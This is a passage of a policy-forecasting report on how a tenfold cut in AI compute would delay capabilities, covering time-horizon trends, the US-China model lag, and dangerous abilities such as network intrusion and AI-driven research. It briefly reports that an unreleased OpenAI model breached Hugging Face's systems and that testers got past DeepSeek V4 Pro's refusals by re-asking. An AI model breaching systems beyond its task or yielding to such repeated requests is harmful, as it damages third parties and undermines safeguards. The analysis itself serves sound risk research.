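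We can also convert the immediate loss into months by comparing it with the horizons METR has measured. Dividing Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours by 2.8 gives 4.2 hours, which is between the horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the setback is two and a half to six months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, it would fall to just below o3's, and the setback would be at least ten months. If it was 66 hours, it would fall to 23 hours, far above Opus 4.5's, and the setback would be less than two and a half months.

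### When compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker designed their equations for a gradual slowdown in compute growth, which could happen even without a policy. They consider it unclear whether compute will keep growing at its current rate through 2030. As an illustration, they used OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, which imply that its compute will keep growing at about the past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterward. With these forecasts, they project that AI agents will reach 50 percent reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. Agents would reach 80 percent reliability on these tasks seven years later than on the old trend.

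Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the doubling time rises from 197 to 394 days, a milestone four doublings away at that point comes 2.2 years late, and one eight doublings away, 4.3 years late. A one-time cut instead delays every later milestone by about the same amount once the gap has stabilized.

With a constant elasticity, the slowdown delays the point at which agents can complete one-week tasks by two years. The delay grows to seven years with the curve that allows the elasticity to fall, as it does in the flattening Llama and Qwen data.

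Progress has already been faster than the trend these projections started from. If horizons had kept doubling every 197 days from GPT-5's original estimate of 2 hours and 17 minutes, they would have reached 40 hours in late 2027, but AI agents reached that level about a year sooner.

### Did more compute cause the growth?

Any two quantities that grow exponentially will appear proportional on a logarithmic chart. OpenAI's staff and spending have also grown exponentially, so the chart alone can't show whether compute, staff or spending lengthened horizons. The test on Llama and Qwen provides better evidence, because within each family the algorithms were nearly the same while compute varied. It supports the immediate loss of 1.5 doublings. The remaining loss, of up to 1.8 doublings, depends on how much a shortage of chips would slow research, which the test didn't measure.

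The recent acceleration is harder to reconcile with the proportional relation. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January revision, puts horizon growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. That is roughly twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. If horizon growth were proportional to compute growth, annual growth in training compute would have had to rise from fivefold to about 29-fold, far above any of Epoch AI's estimates.

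RL may explain the difference, because developers used little compute for it before 2024 and then increased that amount much faster than their total compute. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), one of the forecasters who built the model made this argument and expected growth to return toward its old rate once RL used most of the training compute, since RL could then grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a similar slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November suggests that this slowdown hasn't happened yet.

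If the explanation is right, a cut in compute sets the two stages of training back by different amounts. For a developer whose pretraining compute grows fivefold a year and whose RL compute has grown tenfold in the past six months, cutting both tenfold would undo 1.4 years of growth in pretraining but only about half a year of growth in RL, the stage that had contributed most to its recent progress.

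AI systems that do research themselves could also weaken the link between compute and progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that no such self-sustaining acceleration occurs. METR, however, estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that research by AI systems probably accounts for most of the change (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

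### If each doubling becomes easier

Under a power law with an elasticity of 0.454, every doubling of the horizon takes the same 4.6-fold increase in effective compute. The AI Futures forecasters expect later doublings to take a smaller increase. They argue that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. Such systems would have no finite horizon, so the horizon would have to become infinite by some date, which cannot happen if it keeps doubling at a steady rate.

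Forecasts depend heavily on whether task length is assumed to double at a steady or an accelerating rate. Under one forecaster's settings, the accelerating curve puts the full automation of coding in 2029. Switching to steady doubling and changing nothing else moves the date to 2034, or to 2030 if task length keeps doubling at the recent pace of about every four months. The same forecaster doubts that the speed-up since 2024 is the predicted acceleration, because progress on other benchmarks sped up too, and there is no similar reason to expect their scores to rise without limit.

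Suppose each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the one before. If the first takes a 4.6-fold increase, the tenth takes a 1.8-fold increase. After ten doublings, a tenfold cut in effective compute would undo 3.4 of them, dividing the horizon by more than ten. Under the power law, the same cut would divide it by 2.8.

If effective compute has grown steadily, the setback in years is the same in both cases, because effective compute was a tenth of its current level at the same date in both. But multiplying the 3.4 lost doublings by an old doubling time of 197 days gives 1.8 years, which is too long because the last few doublings each took much less than 197 days. When doublings are speeding up, counting back through the record is safer than using an average rate.

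### How reliable are the human times?

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalyzed METR's results to see how errors in the times humans took to complete tasks would affect them. METR treats each task's human time as exact, even when only a few people finished the task. Allowing for uncertainty in these times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14 percent. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

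Estimating the time lost to a compute cut mostly requires the doubling time, so the estimate would stay the same if every horizon were 2.3 times as long. But agents would reach a fixed threshold about five months earlier, assuming horizons double every 131 days.

METR may have given its longest tasks to its most skilled people, who would have finished them faster than an average professional. Correcting for this would lengthen the horizons of recent models more than those of early ones, which would shorten both the doubling time and the setback. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for this bias, but one of the AI Futures forecasters also suspects it.

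Equal multiples of human time may also reflect different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Elsewhere it rises in a nearly straight line. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The same loss of ability could cut a 30-minute horizon to a few minutes but only halve a much longer one, so a single elasticity can't describe both cases.

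In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the whole trend is misleading for real work. He compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with results from research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same model, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the frontier at the start of September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's data gave about 12 minutes.

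Some difference between test results and real work is to be expected. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to flawed tasks, because no model can reach 80% at any length if more than a fifth of the tasks in a company's records are impossible or badly described. A constant gap between test results and real work wouldn't affect the number of years lost.

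Naam's finding about growth matters more for converting compute into time. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is too short to establish a trend, and METR has found similar exponential growth in several fields outside software. But if horizons on real research work doubled only once a year, a tenfold cut in compute, which immediately removes 1.5 doublings, would remove a year and a half of progress on that work.

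## How far behind are developers who have less compute?

The closest thing we have to an experiment with a compute cut is the United States' restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China, which began in 2022. Chinese developers have perhaps 7 to 25 times less computing power than American ones, and their best models trail the frontier by roughly four to ten months. Taken at face value, this is a lag of about six months for each tenfold deficit in compute, a little less than the setbacks calculated so far. But Chinese developers could learn from stronger American models throughout, which would not be possible if the cut were worldwide.

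### How many months behind?

Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range from 4 to 14 months. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four months, or eight index points. Those two figures don't match well, since the frontier takes about seven months to gain eight points at its average pace.

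The mismatch probably arises because the frontier moves in steps, one for each new model. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153, November 2025). Kimi was therefore five months behind if we count from Gemini and eight if we count from GPT-5. If we instead draw a line rising from GPT-5's score at 14 points a year, the lag is seven months. scaling01 prefers such lines for this reason in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

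The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), measured the lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro with its own set of tests. It fitted the same kind of S-curve as the Epoch index, but to individual tasks and without a separate slope for each benchmark. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. GPT-5.5 was released a day before DeepSeek V4, and its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, was six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber skills.

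Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) agrees on the second figure. On the 70 narrow hacking tasks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. For current open-weight models in general, the institute estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate for cyber skills, from October 2026, of six to seven months, and also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly.

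*How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, gives the longest estimates. It measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given benchmark score and an open model doing so. Across about 110 such intervals on 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The analysis also found that the gap had grown since January 2025, whereas the British institute's estimate shrank.

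China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the performance gap has fallen to about 3 percent, the lowest on record. This difference in scores could correspond to a few weeks or most of a year, depending on how fast scores rise.

### How large is the compute gap?

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI sites from satellite images. They used the number and size of the cooling units to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has 14 times that capacity, or between 8 and 31 times across the interval.

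A site's compute can differ from a developer's, though, because Horinger probably serves many customers and large developers use several sites. For whole countries, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a sevenfold gap. Chinese companies can narrow it by renting chips abroad. The gap in production is wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Nvidia to produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei.

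Few comparable figures exist for individual companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, had revenue of $105 million in all of 2025, according to CAISI. Z.ai can also spend investors' money, but hardly enough to close a gap that large.

The best comparison would be between individual training runs. Epoch AI has estimated the compute used for some models from 2025 and early 2026, though it labels its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

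| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated version | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
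| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Alibaba's model used about a fourteenth of GPT-5's compute and scored only four points lower, which is less than four months of progress at the frontier's average pace. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b used almost the same compute as Alibaba's and came out two days before GPT-5. It scored nine points lower than GPT-5, or about eight points per tenfold difference in compute. That is close to the nine points for the LLaMA models.

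The comparison within OpenAI holds talent and access to methods roughly constant, so I expect it to isolate the effect of compute better than any comparison between countries.

OpenAI may not have put its best methods into a model it gave away, in which case nine points overstates the effect of compute. The scores are also uncertain by several points.

### The lag per tenfold deficit

If a follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's but stays a fixed factor behind, the lag should be proportional to the logarithm of that factor:

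lag per tenfold deficit = lag / log₁₀(leader's compute / follower's compute)

The table applies this to three lags and four compute gaps. The last row uses the roughly 100-fold compute gap between Grok 4 and Alibaba's model.

| Compute gap | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-fold (chips in each country) | 4.7 months | 8.2 months | 11.7 months |
| 14-fold (largest sites) | 3.5 months | 6.1 months | 8.7 months |
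| 25-fold (chip production) | 2.9 months | 5.0 months | 7.2 months |
| 100-fold (largest known training run) | 2.0 months | 3.5 months | 5.0 months |

The values in the table range from 2 to 12 months, with the middle at around six. Combining Epoch AI's longest lag of 14 months with a sevenfold gap would give 16 months.

A six-month gap is surprisingly short. Chinese developers have had less compute for years, so they have also had less for experiments. If they had needed to discover every method themselves, a tenfold deficit could have put them up to 1.4 years behind, which is how long frontier training compute takes to grow tenfold. Even with immediate access to all the leaders' methods, they would be about ten months behind if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Either algorithmic efficiency is growing faster than the threefold a year assumed here, or followers have other advantages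 that the compute figures leave out.

### What followers take from leaders

A follower can read published research, study a leader's products and avoid approaches that the leader has abandoned. It also knows what the leader has shown to be possible. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and according to *How far behind are open models*, DeepSeek's R1 matched its scores on several benchmarks 4.3 months later. DeepSeek had to work out how to train such a model, but it didn't have to use compute to find out whether long reasoning was worth pursuing.

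Distillation helps followers more directly, because a model trained on a stronger model's outputs benefits from the compute used to train the stronger model. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). US officials have a reason to stress distillation, since that explanation suggests export controls work, and people close to the developers have a reason to play it down.

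If the official is right, the lag mostly reflects how long a follower takes to collect a leader's outputs and train on them, and it would stay short even if the compute gap widened. Distilled skills may also be uneven. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding in July 2026. But a week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in 41 attempts, whereas the best models managed it in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. That would make sense if American companies' safeguards block most hacking requests, because followers would then have few good examples to copy.

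### Benchmarks and other differences

Kimi K3's results also show how much a measured lag depends on the choice of test. DeepSeek V4 was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, but eight months behind on a set that CAISI had fixed in advance. V4 scored 97 percent on a high-school mathematics test, above the 92 percent of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but only 44 percent against 60 on a private test of rewriting programs in another language. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by failing to remove the questions from their data, so the private results are probably more accurate. If a 14-fold compute gap corresponds to a lag of eight to ten months, a tenfold gap corresponds to seven to nine months.

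Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. Testers often run Chinese models through outside providers to keep their questions secret, and *How far behind are open models* warns that faulty installations by those providers can lower the models' scores. OpenAI has had access to some FrontierMath questions, which may have raised closed models' scores.

Compute also doesn't account for the whole lag. American developers have more business customers, who reveal where the models fail by using them, and companies differ in talent and in what they choose to build. Grok 4 used roughly eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored lower. If differences like these can outweigh an eightfold compute advantage between two American companies, they could easily lengthen or shorten a Chinese company's lag behind an American one by several months.

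### Why a worldwide cut would be different

A worldwide cut in compute would slow the leaders' research as well as the followers'. Today, a developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute still learns most of the methods discovered by developers with more. If those methods triple algorithmic efficiency every year, the follower's efficiency rises about ninefold in two years. After a worldwide cut, everyone would depend on research done with fewer chips. If experiment compute fell tenfold, efficiency would rise only 1.4-fold to 1.7-fold a year, as calculated earlier, or two- to threefold in two years.

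Developers could still distill their models from before the cut, but those models would no longer improve. Today's lag therefore probably understates the setback from a worldwide cut, and understates even more how far the world would fall behind where it would have been without the cut. On its own, the part of the Chinese lag that comes from talent, customers or strategy would make today's lag overstate the setback, because a cut wouldn't impose those disadvantages on American companies. But that part would have to be most of the lag to cancel out the benefit Chinese developers get from having someone to copy.

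### Does scarcity make developers more efficient?

An opposing argument is that developers waste compute when they have plenty, and that a shortage would force them to find better methods. DeepSeek is the usual example. DeepSeek-V3, described in a technical report from December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the 6*ND* rule takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The whole run took 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips.

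DeepSeek designed several of its methods around its hardware. It did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process than the usual 16-bit ones, and compressed the data the model keeps in memory while processing text. It also arranged the work so that chips could keep computing while data moved between them. The often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million assumes $2 per chip-hour and leaves out earlier research and experiments.

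The updated R1, built on this model, matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's index score three months later with an eighth of the compute. If the compute needed for a given score falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, three months of ordinary progress would account for a factor of only 1.6. The rest could come from DeepSeek's ingenuity, distillation or errors in the estimates. But a company doesn't need to be short of chips to train an efficient model. OpenAI, which had far more chips, got almost the same score from gpt-oss-120b two months after the updated R1, with slightly more compute than DeepSeek.

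DeepSeek's later progress is a better test, because its training compute hardly changed. From the updated R1 in May 2025 to V3.2 in December, its score rose by 4.3 points, or about eight points a year. Ho and colleagues' estimate for the whole field at fixed compute is equivalent to seven points a year. Two uncertain scores can't rule out a benefit from scarce compute, but they don't show a large one. At eight points a year, DeepSeek would take 1.1 years to make up the nine points lost from a tenfold cut in compute. American companies were still improving their models while DeepSeek made this progress.

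DeepSeek also publishes many of its methods, so companies with more compute can use them too, which raises the frontier without necessarily narrowing the gap. DeepSeek's V4 is now only modestly cheaper to run than the most comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI found that V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

DeepSeek is trying to get many more chips. It plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

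## What would a tenfold cut mean for dangerous capabilities?

The setbacks calculated so far are averages over many skills, most of them harmless. People who propose compute cuts worry mainly about a few abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, helping to make biological weapons and doing AI research without human help. With a tenth of the compute, the hacking milestones of 2026 would probably have come about seven months later, or well over a year later if the shortage had also slowed research. Models would have kept the abilities they already had. For AI research, the conversion from compute to time may itself change, because a cut would slow the development of systems that also affect how fast AI progresses.

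### How developers define the danger line

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or government judges that a new kind of serious harm becomes possible. AI companies publish these thresholds in their safety frameworks and plan stronger safeguards for models that reach them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas. The table paraphrases the "High" threshold for each, based on the wording in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

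| Area | OpenAI's High threshold |
|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives people with only basic training meaningful help in making known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered |
| Cybersecurity | The model removes obstacles to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets |
| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 |

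Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the next level in cybersecurity, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. These definitions may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

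GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy matched each capability level with required safeguards, and that the company committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes that version's threshold for AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is plausibly the cause.

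Except for this last one, the thresholds describe things that a model can or can't do for someone. An average score may not show whether a model can do them. For example, a model that gets two thirds of the way through a network on average may never take the network over, while a slightly better one may do it regularly.

### Which models broke into the simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to do so. In May, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model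 also finished a second range, Cooling Tower.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It had stronger defenses, and its designers had not planted a way in. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed.

| Range | Reported | Models that finished it | Model that didn't |
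|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April and May 2026 | Mythos Preview (3 of 10 attempts, newer version 6 of 10), GPT-5.5 (3 of 10) | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview (3 of 10) | Earlier Mythos Preview |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (11 of 11 completed runs), GPT-6.2 Astra (12 of 12) | GPT-5.6 Sol |

GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to solve Zero Energy, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's judgment that both models are at the Critical level.

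The test conditions favored the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The public version might not get into a real company. But models have also caused harm outside simulations. Another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

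### How much later would these results have come?

AISI compared finished models from different companies, so its results show when capabilities appeared but don't isolate the effect of training compute. To estimate a delay, we have to assume that effect is the same as for general software tasks, where a tenfold cut shortens time horizons by about 1.5 doublings at first and by up to 3.3 if it also slows research for years.

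AISI also measures time horizons for hacking, at 80 percent reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that they had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, 1.5 doublings take 7 months and 3.3 doublings take about 16. The next table adds these delays to the dates of AISI's results to estimate when those results would have come if developers had always had a tenth of their actual compute. The delays for Zero Energy start from November 2026, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

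| Milestone | Actual date | With smaller training runs only | With slower research too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | November 2026 | August 2027 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | December 2026 | September 2027 |
| Zero Energy | November 2026 | June 2027 | March 2028 |

The right-hand column is the less certain of the two, because it assumes that researchers can't make up for missing chips at all.

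The doubling time is also uncertain. AISI's previous estimate, from November 2025, was 8 months, which would make the delays 12 and 26 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster growth. Faster growth would make the delays shorter than in the table. AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the full ability of such models.

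Chinese developers, who have much less compute, provide a rough check. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on narrow tasks, but on the cyber range The Last Ones it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks but did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even at release. A compute deficit may therefore delay developers more on long attacks than on separate skills. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and it can't tell whether the Chinese models lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry through a long plan.

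### Gradual and steep improvement

If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, cutting the frontier's effective compute tenfold delays every level of ability by about ten months. The delay is the same whether an ability improves slowly or suddenly, because the whole curve shifts by the same amount. How much protection the delay gives depends on how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model breaks into a certain network in 90 percent of its attempts, so its odds of success are 9 to 1. Suppose also that a tenfold cut in effective compute divides those odds by 3 on a gradual curve and by 1,000 on a steep one. An attacker can make up for a lower success rate by trying again, and each attempt in this example costs $168.

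| | Gradual | Steep |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate after a tenfold cut | 75% | 0.9% |
| Attempts needed for a 90% chance of getting in at least once | 2 | 257 |
| Cost of those attempts | About $340 | About $43,000 |
| Time the frontier takes to go from 10% to 90% success | 3.4 years | 6.5 months |

On the steep curve, the tenfold cut removes the ability for most purposes, because a real network's defenders would probably notice an intruder long before the 257th attempt. On the gradual curve, the cut makes little difference to the attacker, and there is no single date when the ability became dangerous.

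The evidence includes both kinds of curve, sometimes for the same two models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on tests that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Success rose from 14 to 63 percent on the easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on the medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones, so the odds of success rose between 2.4-fold and 10-fold. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and GPT-6 Astra always succeeded. Both kinds of curve can also appear in a single test. On The Last Ones, the average number of steps completed, out of 32, rose moderately from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview, but only Mythos Preview ever reached the end.

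With a tenth of the training compute, GPT-6 Astra would have failed on Zero Energy if it originally had less than ten times the effective compute of GPT-5.6 Sol, because the cut would have put it below a model that always failed. If it had 30 times Sol's effective compute, and the compute needed to succeed was equally likely to lie anywhere between the two models on a logarithmic scale, there is a 68 percent chance that a tenfold cut would have prevented success. OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to settle this.

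Attackers can also make up for a weaker model by letting it work longer. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon on hacking tasks rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it could use ten million tokens instead of two million. If time horizon follows a power law in tokens between those two budgets, using about four times as many tokens would offset the 2.8-fold drop in time horizon from a tenfold cut in training compute. A cut in chips would leave fewer tokens for the economy as a whole, but a single determined attacker needs only a small share of them.

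### Biological weapons

AISI has found that current models do better than PhD-level experts on questions about biology and chemistry, including laboratory procedures and how to fix experiments that go wrong. The results don't show how these scores depend on training compute, so we can't use them to estimate how many months of biological ability a tenfold cut would remove. Applying the average setback of six to ten months to biology would be a guess.

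A cut might also come too late for this ability. If models passed the expert level more than ten months before the cut, new models set back ten months would still be above that level.

Scoring better than an expert on written questions is also different from meeting OpenAI's threshold, which concerns whether a novice could actually make something dangerous. A novice has to work with living material, and a failed experiment may set them back weeks, while a hacker only needs more compute to have a model try again. Small losses in a model's reliability might therefore matter more in biology than in hacking, but finding out would require tests with real novices and models of different sizes.

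### Abilities that existing models already have

A compute cut delays abilities that no model has yet, but existing models keep the abilities they have. If governments had switched off 90 percent of the world's AI chips the day after AISI published its Zero Energy results, GPT-6.2 Astra would still have been able to break into the network. Fewer copies could have run at the same time, which would hinder an attack on thousands of companies at once, but an attack on one company needs only one copy. Even if scarcity raised the price of computing tenfold, a typical run on Zero Energy would cost $1,680.

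Developers can control closed models without cutting compute, for example by refusing customers, monitoring what they do or withdrawing the model. AISI notes that developers permanently lose these options when they publish a model's weights. Anyone can then remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines. Refusals did little to hinder AISI's tests of open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got around that by asking a few more times.

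### The falling cost of a known ability

Better methods also reduce the compute needed to train a new model with an ability that older models already have. Suppose an ability currently takes a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP and governments limit all runs to 10²⁵. The limit keeps new models from having that ability until better methods reduce the compute needed tenfold. As with recovery from a cut, that takes 2.1 years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and less if it falls faster. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would keep the ability out of new models for twice as long.

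A cut would slow this decline to the extent that it slows research, but probably wouldn't stop it. Many developers don't yet use the best methods that others have found, and they can adopt those without any new discoveries. They can also train on the outputs of a stronger model, as long as someone still runs one.

Prices give some idea of how fast known hacking abilities get cheaper to use. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out five months after Opus 4.5 with similar ability. On tasks that both models always solved, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. These are list prices, which include profit margins and any discounts, so changes in them may overstate or understate the change in compute. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost on Zero Energy was 2.6 times lower than its predecessor's.

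AISI regards the lag of open models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same ability without safeguards. A worldwide cut in compute might lengthen that time by slowing the development of open models. A cut that applied only to the largest training runs would slow the leading models while open models kept catching up.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

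In every conversion so far, the rate of progress depends only on people and chips. If AI systems do much of the research, the rate also depends on how capable those systems are.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed 46 percent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March (*Research acceleration*, 2026). People still have to do much of the work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the tasks that involved writing code for running models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

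METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's in-house capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

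Including other developers' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic fits its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also says it is plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic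 that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

The faster pace shortens the setback from a cut, but recovery depends on whether that pace would continue with fewer chips.

### When research feeds on itself

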